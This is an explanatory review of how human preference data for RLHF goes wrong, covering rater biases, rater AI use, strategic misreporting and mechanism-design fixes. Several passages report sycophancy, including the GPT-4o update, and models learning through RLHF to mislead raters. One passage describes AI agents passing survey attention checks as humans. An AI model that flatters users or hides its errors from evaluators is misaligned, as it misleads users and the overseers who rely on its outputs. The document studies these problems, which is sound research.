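*Skywork-Reward-V2* applied a similar idea to 40 million comparisons. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels, using a search engine for factual claims and running code to test it. Language models labelled a larger set, with similar human-checked comparisons as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the result, looked for checked comparisons that it got wrong, and collected more like them. After eight rounds, they had about a million labelled pairs.

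The second stage used no human labour. The team compared the remaining labels with the predictions of their reward models, asked language models to settle many of the conflicts, and kept 26 million comparisons in all. Without this selection, adding 12 million comparisons to an early version of the dataset had not improved the reward model.

Checking the answers seems to have mattered more than having people read them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports an average benchmark score of 71.0 for the starting reward model. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points with search engines and other tools. In a separate test, language models working without human guidance added only 0.1 points.

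The finished model also picked the better answer in 86.5% of comparisons where the worse answer was more attractively presented, against 49.3% for the team's earlier model of the same size. This is the best evidence here that a repair can reduce a shared error, although the figures come from the developers and the new model had far more training data. The method could also spread a bias that the human checkers missed, because its second stage selects comparisons that agree with reward models trained on the checkers' work.

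### Confident answers seem more accurate

Sincere raters can share an error without knowing it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the 1,500 answers, another marked errors in them, and a third judged how assertive and complex they were. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate how many errors the answers really contained.

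Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality score, where 1 would be a perfect match. The missed errors are stronger evidence of bias than this correlation, which could arise because better answers also sound more confident.

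Carelessness isn't a good explanation either. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers written for a different prompt, and raters scored them below the other answer over 97% of the time. But raters also marked more factual errors in these misplaced answers, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have influenced how they judged its details. The study and the models are from 2023, and newer models may make errors that are even harder to spot.

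Length is a more ambiguous case, because a longer answer may be better. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 for a reward model trained on the original labels and 0.29 for one trained after Wu flipped 30% of them at random. Random errors may hide subtle signs of quality more than an obvious one like length, in which case careless raters can strengthen a bias that they didn't introduce.

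### Raters who defend an answer they rejected

Some developers ask raters to justify their choices in writing, partly to guard against thoughtless ratings. Wu tested how firmly people hold the preferences they justify. Fifty people on Prolific each made 20 comparisons. In four of these, the page that asked for a justification presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't object in 91% of these 200 cases.

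For example, one person chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed them the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and they praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while rating. The 91% figure is not an error rate for labels, because a normal rating system records the first choice and doesn't swap it. Participants saw only one answer on the second page, and some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a fluent justification is weak evidence of a good reason for the choice.

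### How training amplifies a taste for agreement

Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in existing preference data, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. They also found that several commercial chatbots favoured users' beliefs over the truth, a tendency known as sycophancy.

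*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how a modest bias of this kind can grow. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the model agrees with it 30% of the time before training. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correct one 60% of the time, so the score gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41. At β = 1, the model will agree 39% of the time after training. At β = 5, it will agree 76% of the time, more often than the raters preferred agreement. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would reach 7% at β = 5.

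To see how common such gaps are, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The researchers didn't trace the scores back to individual raters, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a bias in the reward model, but not how much of that bias came from people.

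Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 30%. Unlike a correction for random flips, this can work against a shared error, because the developer knows which way the error leans. It requires software that can reliably detect agreement with a false claim. The researchers prove that the penalty is the smallest change that prevents sycophancy from increasing, but they haven't tested it in training.

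Training can also make a model's mistakes harder for raters to see. Wu cites work by Wen and colleagues which found that language models can learn through RLHF to mislead people. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are wrong and raters notice 30 of the mistakes, so they approve 70 answers. After more training, the same raters may notice only ten mistakes and approve 90 answers, even though 40 are still wrong. The developer can't tell from the higher approval rate whether the model has become more accurate or more convincing.

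### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, is the best-documented case of this problem in a widely used chatbot. OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

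OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, it said it believed that the thumbs ratings, together with changes to how the model used memory and recent data, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says they can favour agreeable answers.

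Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations and the trial with users looked good. It went ahead, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of approval that the trial measured, so the trial wasn't independent confirmation. A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but it wouldn't have shown that they liked it for a bad reason. The testers were few, but they were judging how the model behaved rather than how much users liked it.

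Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users' ratings of answers to their own questions might be especially risky, because users may believe the mistakes in their questions and so be more likely than a separate rater to prefer answers that repeat them. OpenAI's account includes no test of this. OpenAI also describes its explanation as an early assessment and gives no results from training the model without the thumbs signal.

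OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release, and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics were good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change may help if people eventually tire of flattery, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval.

### When the raters aren't typical of the users

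Raters can produce a shared error even when each reports their own preference accurately. Suppose a chatbot's users belong to two equally large groups. In the first, 80% prefer answer A, and in the second, 30% do, so 55% of all users prefer A. If only a fifth of the raters come from the first group, A will get 40% of the labels (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) and lose. Adding more raters from the same source would produce the same result.

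Developers and researchers often restrict who can be a rater to improve quality. Hosking and colleagues accepted only native English speakers whose previous work had a 100% approval rate. Wu required fluent English and a desktop computer. These requirements are sensible ways to find people who can do the task, but they exclude many chatbot users.

Wu's raters agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time, while Anthropic's own researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. A reward model trained on one group's labels could therefore rank many answers differently from a model trained on another group's. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from taste, because the groups judged different comparisons and may not have been equally careful.

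If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, weighting the labels can correct the imbalance. In the example, each label from the smaller group would count 2.5 times and each label from the larger group 0.625 times, which brings A back to 55%. But the developer has to know which differences between people matter and have recorded them. Weighting also can't restore the views of a group that supplied no raters.

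## Raters who let an AI do the rating

A developer who weights labels by group needs each label to be the opinion of the person who submitted it. A label doesn't meet that requirement if the rater gave both answers to a chatbot and submitted the chatbot's choice. The choice may well be right, but the developer paid to learn what a person thought after reading the answers.

When a rater submits a chatbot's opinion, the developer pays for something it could have bought for less than a cent. A bigger problem is that the developer will treat the label as independent human evidence. Suppose a developer uses human labels to test an AI judge that agrees with careful people 70% of the time. If 30% of those labels secretly come from the same judge, the measured agreement will be 79% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) instead of 70%.

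### What the AI does for the rater

In the comparison about gold and silver necklaces, a rater might choose the short answer and then ask a chatbot to write the justification. The preference label is still genuine, but the justification no longer helps a reviewer judge whether the rater read the answers. If the rater writes the justification and the chatbot only corrects the grammar, both the choice and the reasons are the rater's own.

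When a rater translates their own justification into English, little changes. But a rater who reads both answers in machine translation can check the facts and still misjudge the tone, because the translator may have changed it.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes partial use of AI from handing over the whole task, and notes that there is no clear line between them. A rater who reads a chatbot's opinion before forming their own may sincerely come to agree with it. Whether any of this counts as misconduct depends on the project's rules.

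### How common it is

The early estimates are from 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper, and trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The classifier identified 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33% to 46%) as AI-written, depending on how strict they made it. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, a follow-up that July by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific had used AI for the same task.

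The researchers chose summaries because writing them is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot. Choosing between two answers takes less work, so raters may have less reason to use AI, but writing a justification for each choice is more like writing a summary.

More recent figures for text are similar. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported AI use in text-heavy crowd work at nearly a third. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. People also copy and paste for reasons other than using AI, so the 45% isn't an estimate of AI use.

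By 2025, software could also complete entire surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. The trials show that an agent can pass as a person, but they don't measure how often people use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

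In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents. They then gave the five tests that best separated the two groups to respondents on seven survey platforms. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 41% on Mechanical Turk, and between 8.6% and 19.6% on the other five platforms. Mechanical Turk has since announced that it would take no new customers from the end of July 2026.

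A study that Prolific funded, using Prolific's own detection tool, found fewer suspicious responses. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders test the tool. Even so, both studies found far more suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. The Prolific team thinks those responses came from scripted bots, because their quality was poor and chatbots outperformed people on the same survey.

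Neither study shows how many people consult a chatbot on some questions and answer the rest themselves. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues say their tests may miss these people. Asking people directly isn't reliable either. Veselovsky and colleagues caught 31 workers through strong signs of AI use, but only 11 of them admitted it. None of these studies looked at people who rate chatbot answers.

### Removals from OpenAI projects

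The best evidence about raters comes from journalism. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media that contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people, had lost their work for using AI. One contractor said people used AI "all the time" and that "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using it and showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

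Some contractors who review other contractors' work have written instructions not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of a single clue. These reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to translate or correct their comments.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

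Cox's account of AI use relies on internal documents and three anonymous contractors. Mercor's statement supports the claim that companies forbid AI use and remove people for it, but it doesn't show how common AI use is. "Tons" in a group of thousands could mean 1% or 20%. The number of removals also depends on how closely reviewers check and how often they wrongly accuse someone.

### Why agreement checks reward copying

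In the earlier example, where answer A is better in 70% of comparisons, careful raters earn 0.15 points under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts agreement on unrelated comparisons. Suppose instead that all the raters copy one model that is right 80% of the time, as often as a careful rater. They always agree on shared comparisons, and their labels on unrelated comparisons still match 53% of the time, so they earn 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 points.

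Raters can gain by copying the model even when few others do. A lone copier earns 0.15 for almost no work, or 0.20 if the model is right 90% of the time. If a fifth of raters copy the model, each copier earns about 0.22 on average, and each careful rater still earns 0.15.

Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness. It would treat two raters who copied the same chatbot as highly reliable, just as it would the two raters in the earlier example who always picked the longer answer. Gold questions may not help, because developers choose comparisons with a clear answer, and an AI will usually get those right. Repeated questions don't help if the model gives the same answer both times. Checks against a trusted evaluator, which Gao and colleagues prefer to peer prediction, catch copiers only where the AI and the evaluator disagree.

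*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding raters only for agreement that an AI's labels don't explain. The developer gets an AI's label for every comparison, then scores the comparisons where the AI chose A separately from those where it chose B. Raters who copied the same labels always choose A in the first group, so they agree on unrelated comparisons as often as on shared ones and earn nothing. Careful raters still agree more often than chance, partly because they notice some of the same mistakes by the AI.

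| Average points per comparison | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Scored separately by the AI's label |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| All copy the AI | 0.47 | 0 |
| One copies, colleagues careful | 0.15 | 0 |

The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labeled by four people. They replaced up to a fifth of the raters with simulated raters who copied GPT-4, and others with simulated raters who answered at random or usually gave the most common label. The new method scored a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 68% for Dawid and Skene's method and 65% for simple agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, both older methods did so 41% of the time or less, below the 50% expected by chance.

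An 85% success rate is too low to justify dismissing a rater on the score alone. The method works best when the developer uses the same model as the copiers; with a different model, much of the agreement between copied labels and human ones remained. A sincere rater whose tastes happened to match the AI's would earn nothing.

### How well the countermeasures work

Veselovsky and colleagues tested restrictions on AI use with 720 Prolific workers, randomly divided into nine groups. With no restrictions, the estimated rate of AI use was 27.6%. Asking workers to use their own words made almost no difference. Telling them directly not to use AI lowered the estimate to 24.0%, and also showing the abstract as an image, to make copying harder, lowered it to 15.9%. These results date from July 2023, and such obstacles are probably less effective now.

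The direct request also had a drawback. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those from workers who received the request kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's important keywords. AI-written summaries kept more keywords than human ones but resembled one another much more closely. A developer who only wants good summaries might accept that similarity, but it would hide the differences from one who wants to know how people's preferences vary.

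Typing records are more promising. In the study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, they were the most effective single test. They flagged every commercial agent that worked without human help and none of the people tested in person. But they require typed text, so a developer would have to ask raters for a written justification as well as a click. Timing and pasting are weaker evidence. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* argues that unusual response times don't imply bots. In Veselovsky and colleagues' first Prolific study, the classifier labelled 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text, and 9% when they hadn't. Pasting is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not enough to accuse anyone.

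Tests for AI use can flag innocent raters, as can checks for disagreement with the consensus. Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and the tests catch all of them but also flag 2.4% of the others. The developer would flag 728 people, of whom 228, or 31%, would not have used AI. Developers need to try the tests on known humans first, because more than 16% of people failed some of the tests that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues rejected.

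The researchers also invited experts to build agents that could pass the tests. Six agents failed, all built by designers who didn't know the tests. Another, whose designer knew them in full, was never caught by the tests it attempted, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost would deter people less in better-paid work. At the $50 an hour Outlier advertised, a person would earn $6.83 for the 8.2 minutes the survey took. The researchers recommend changing the tests regularly so that nobody can prepare for them.

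Identity checks make it harder to trade accounts or run many at once, but they don't stop a verified specialist from asking a chatbot which answer is better. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a trade in Mechanical Turk account numbers, and cites evidence that some apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English.

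Changing the task can make copying harder. Rilla and colleagues suggest spoken answers or live video sessions, in which a developer could ask raters to explain their choices. Supervising every comparison would be expensive, and recording people at home raises privacy concerns, so these methods are more practical for a small sample of the work.

Text detectors can't help with a label that only records a choice between A and B. They also did poorly on text in 2023, when OpenAI's detector flagged 26% of AI-written texts and GPTZero flagged six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The classifier that Veselovsky and colleagues trained for their task was about 97% accurate on abstracts it hadn't seen, but they had human summaries from before ChatGPT to train it on. A developer starting a new rating project wouldn't have these.

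### Using AI openly

Some researchers think raters should have AI help, as long as the developer knows about it and controls it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by fact-checking AI answers. Combining AI and human ratings according to how confident the AI was worked better than using either alone.

Suppose, for example, that an AI is confident on 60% of comparisons and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the rest. People are right on 80% of the comparisons where the AI is confident and 75% of the others. The AI alone would be right 81% of the time, and people alone 78%. Using the AI where it is confident and people elsewhere would raise accuracy to 87%. If the people secretly copied the AI, accuracy would fall back to 81%, and the developer would be paying them for ratings the AI could have given without them.

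Jain and colleagues also gave raters an AI assistant, which made them even more accurate. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to always defer to the assistant, which would remove the benefit of involving a person.

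The case is weaker when the question is about opinion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, showed crowdworkers an AI's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions made the workers more confident but not faster. Workers often adopted them, which changed the distribution of labels and made AI models look more accurate when the researchers tested them against those labels.

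AI help doesn't always improve factual work either. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that teams with AI help were no better than unassisted teams at assessing whether social science research could be reproduced. A developer trying AI assistance could record each rater's own choice first, then show the AI's evidence and record any change separately. The developer could then measure whether the help improves accuracy and still have the unaided opinions.

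## Raters who misreport to steer the model

A rater who reads both answers and consults nobody may still misreport a preference, exaggerating or reversing it to pull the model towards what they want. How much they can gain depends on how the developer combines the raters' reports.

Suppose five raters say how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, with higher numbers meaning more detail. They want 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The developer uses the average of their reports, which is 0.46 if all five are honest. But the last rater can raise the average to 0.9 by reporting 3.1, because (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 3.1)/5 = 0.9.

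Limiting the scale reduces the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. If reports must lie between 0 and 1, the last rater can raise the average only to 0.48, but the others can exaggerate too. If they all do, the three who want the least detail report 0 and the other two report 1. The average is then 0.4, and no rater can do better by changing their own report. The developer sees a group divided between two extremes, although nobody wanted 0 and only one person wanted anything near 1.

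If the developer uses the median instead, the setting is 0.4 whether the last rater reports 0.9 or 3.1. That rater can move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which would take it further from what they want. The median is therefore strategyproof here, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. However, it doesn't reflect how much the outer raters differ from the middle one.

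### Steering with a choice between two answers

A rater who can only choose A or B can't misreport a numerical score, but can still mislead the developer about what they care about. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that a rater values an answer as a weighted sum of its qualities, where each weight is how much the rater cares about that quality. The developer estimates the weights from the rater's choices, and a strategic rater chooses as if they had different weights.

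One of their examples has two raters. Say one cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. The developer can train a balanced model or a detailed but cold one, and picks whichever has the higher total score.

| | Balanced model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the rater who wants detail | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Score from the rater who wants warmth | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | **1.00** | 0.75 |
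| Score if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the pretence | 0.50 | **0.75** |

The first rater can pretend to dislike warmth by voting for the colder of two equally detailed answers. The developer then picks the detailed model, which raises the first rater's real satisfaction from 0.50 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.50 to 0. A similar misreport works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect the least satisfied rater.

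A rater can also gain by reversing a single preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that RLHF implicitly combines labels by the Borda count. In this voting system, a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Suppose three raters prefer answer X to Y and Y to Z, while two prefer Y to X and X to Z. If everyone judges all three pairs honestly, X wins eight comparisons, Y seven and Z none. If the two raters falsely say that Z beats X, X drops to six wins and Y comes first, although most raters prefer X to Y.

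In the worst case, one strategic rater can ruin the model for everyone else. Suppose a developer chooses the model with the highest total value to ten raters. Model A is worth 1 to each of nine raters and nothing to the tenth. Model B is worth 0.01 to the tenth and nothing to the others, and it uses many semicolons, which no rater cares about. If the tenth rater pretends to like semicolons so much that B is worth 10 to them, B wins by 10 to 9. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a published method is vulnerable to this kind of attack. The attack works only if the developer lets one rater claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined.

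### What a strategyproof method can cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategyproof training method, one in which no rater can gain by misreporting, cannot guarantee picking the model with the highest total satisfaction. With k raters, the model it picks can be k times worse than the best one, however many labels the method has.

Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. The theorem applies when voters may rank the candidates in any order, at least three candidates can win, and the rule picks a winner without using chance. Under these conditions, any strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

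To apply the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer the model could give, and each voter becomes a rater. A rater values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof way to run the election, so it would have to let one rater decide the outcome or never pick more than two of the answers.

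Suppose there are five raters, and the method always picks Ana's favourite answer. Her favourite is everyone else's last choice, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method picks an answer worth about 1 to the five raters combined, although her second choice is worth nearly 5. A method that can only choose between two answers can do just as badly, because the raters may value neither of them.

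Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose five raters each have a different favourite, but all have the same second choice and like it almost as much. A developer who picks a rater at random and uses that rater's favourite will never choose the shared second choice, even though it would please everyone.

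A method can do as badly as these examples show, but it may usually do better. For instance, if all five raters had the same favourite, obeying only one of them would still give all five what they wanted.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the developer can adjust each quality of the model independently. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), then works as follows:

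1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's labels alone, with a margin of error.
2. For each quality, find all the medians that are possible within those margins.
3. Score each candidate model using the possible medians that are least favourable to it.
4. Choose the model with the highest of these pessimistic scores.

With perfect estimates, only the sign of each median affects the model. The developer makes the model as warm as possible if the median weight on warmth is positive, and as cold as possible if it is negative. A rater who likes warmth can't gain by pretending to dislike it, and exaggerating how much they like it changes nothing.

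The method depends heavily on the assumption of independence. This assumption fails in the example with two models, where the developer could get more detail only by giving up warmth. It often fails for real chatbots too, since an answer can't be both brief and exhaustive. The method also assumes that the developer knows which qualities matter, that raters' scores are weighted sums of those qualities, and that each rater's comparisons reveal their view of every quality.

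The method is only approximately strategyproof because real estimates contain errors, which can change the sign of a median and let raters gain slightly by misreporting. The limit on what a rater can gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of labels per rater. Nvidia's raters contributed about 25 labels each. With 2,500 each, the limit would be a tenth as high.

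Even if every rater is honest, the model may fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average and shrinks as the number of raters k grows. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with k. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each must supply four times as many labels to keep the second term from growing, so the project needs eight times as many labels in total.

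The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the average as more people take part, which happens when tastes are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60% of people like emoji slightly (a weight of 0.1) and 40% strongly dislike them (a weight of −1). The average weight is −0.34 but the median is 0.1, so the method would favor emoji no matter how many raters took part.

### Settling each question by vote

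Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study models that face a series of choices between two answers. They prove that a developer can make training strategyproof by letting raters vote on each choice separately and counting only which answer each rater picks. A rater who votes against their own preference can only reduce the chance that the model gives the answer they prefer.

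They also show that ordinary RLHF has the same average effect on people as picking a random rater for each question and copying their label, if the training questions are typical of those the model will face. RLHF is therefore strategyproof if raters always choose the answer they prefer.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater with a mild preference for A might choose it only 60% of the time. If five raters supply equal numbers of labels, one such rater can always choose A and so raise the model's chance of choosing it by eight percentage points. A self-consistency check wouldn't catch this rater, because their repeated choices would always match, while an honest rater's would match only 52% of the time.

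The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply when raters vote on each question separately, because each vote has only two options and a rater's opinion on one question doesn't depend on the result of another. A chatbot that writes its own answer has far more than two options, so this reasoning doesn't carry over directly.

Voting can also give very poor results when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly disagree. In the worst case, picking a rater at random provides almost none of the satisfaction that the best model would. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this method on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and in all four datasets it lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable satisfaction. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers would have been worse off than with a model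 that chose at random.

### Charging raters for their influence

Economists have long studied a different remedy, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. In the example with two models, an honest rater who wants detail pays nothing, because the other rater gets the balanced model whether or not the first rater reports. If the first rater lies, the developer switches to the detailed model and the other rater loses 0.50. The liar then pays 0.50 for a model worth 0.75 to them, which leaves 0.25 instead of the 0.50 they would have kept by being honest.

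In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to groups that share the cost of training a model, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city. They prove that without payments, a group that sees some value in every answer but likes some more than others can always gain by lying, for instance by understating how much it values its least favourite answer.

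Their version of the VCG payment accounts for the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Under it, each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other groups report. The researchers also trained real language models and found misreports that benefited the group making them until the payments were added.

This payment scheme works better for a few groups buying a model than for thousands of people paid to rate one. To calculate the payments exactly, the developer has to know which model it would have chosen without each rater, and Nvidia's dataset had over 6,400 raters. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) rejects the standard VCG method because finding the exact best language model is intractable. Raters would also have to put a monetary value on their preferences.

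Raters can avoid the payments by colluding. If two raters each claim that the detailed model is worth 10 to them, either claim is enough to decide the result. Removing one claim would not change the result, so neither rater pays anything.

### Giving more weight to accurate raters

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence instead of money as the reward. In each round, raters state the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer trains a model on the weighted average of these reports and later learns from customers which answer was actually better. It then updates each rater's weight:

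new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The step size α controls how quickly a rater's weight falls. For five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives α ≈ 0.12.

Suppose a rater believes that customers have an 80% chance of preferring A. An honest report of 0.8 has an expected squared error of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²), while an exaggerated report of 1 has an expected squared error of 0.20. If this happened in every round, the honest rater would have about 1.6 times the exaggerator's weight after 100 rounds.

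Hao and Duan compare the developer's errors with those of the most accurate single rater. The average gap per round never disappears with equal weights, but with their method it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Their simulations show the same pattern, though they used randomly generated rater preferences and correct answers.

Hao and Duan also say that honesty is not a rater's best strategy under the median rule. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the two papers make different assumptions about what raters want. Hao and Duan assume that raters want influence for its own sake, so under the median rule they all try to submit the middle report. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters want a particular kind of model, so raters who misstate which qualities they like act against their own interests.

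The second assumption seems more realistic for someone trying to steer a model. Such a rater could make accurate predictions for months to build up weight, then use it to push for the model they want. Hao and Duan's method also needs customers to reveal a correct answer. If customers prefer short answers, a rater who prefers long ones can keep their own influence only by predicting the customers' taste.

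### Whether real raters would do this

A consistent slant in someone's ratings doesn't prove that they are trying to steer the model, because they may have no preference to misreport. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people often give ratings without a settled opinion, especially on questions of value. In the two datasets it examines, inconsistent ratings leaned in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

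Raters also need some idea of how the developer will use their labels. Developers combine labels in very different ways and often don't explain their choices, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. This makes elaborate strategies difficult. To make Y win in the example with three answers, the two raters had to know that X was its main rival. Simple exaggeration takes much less knowledge, since a rater who wants shorter answers can vote for the shorter one every time.

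Many hired raters have little reason to misreport to steer the model. They may never use the finished model, and they risk losing work if a reviewer notices that they aren't following the guidelines. One rater among thousands also has very little influence. If a developer averages reports between 0 and 1 from 6,400 people, one person can change the result by at most 0.00016, though a coordinated group of 640 could change it by up to 0.1.

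The best experimental evidence that people try to influence what an AI learns comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of the game in which the researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI. People who believed they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the payouts were between $1 and $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

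These people changed their behaviour because they cared what an AI would learn, which is a premise of all the theories above. But they were teaching it fairness at their own expense, and weren't necessarily trying to get an AI that suited them better. The change persisted after the researchers told them that the training had ended, so it may have been partly habit. Treiman and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* that earlier work hadn't shown whether people follow a social norm in such cases or deliberately pursue their own gain. None of these experiments involved rating chatbot answers.

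Hao and Duan give the real-world example of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, supposedly to have more influence on a combined forecast. But forecasters could have other reasons, since people probably mind an unexpected shower more than an unexpected dry day. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might misreport to promote narratives they favour, but don't describe a case.

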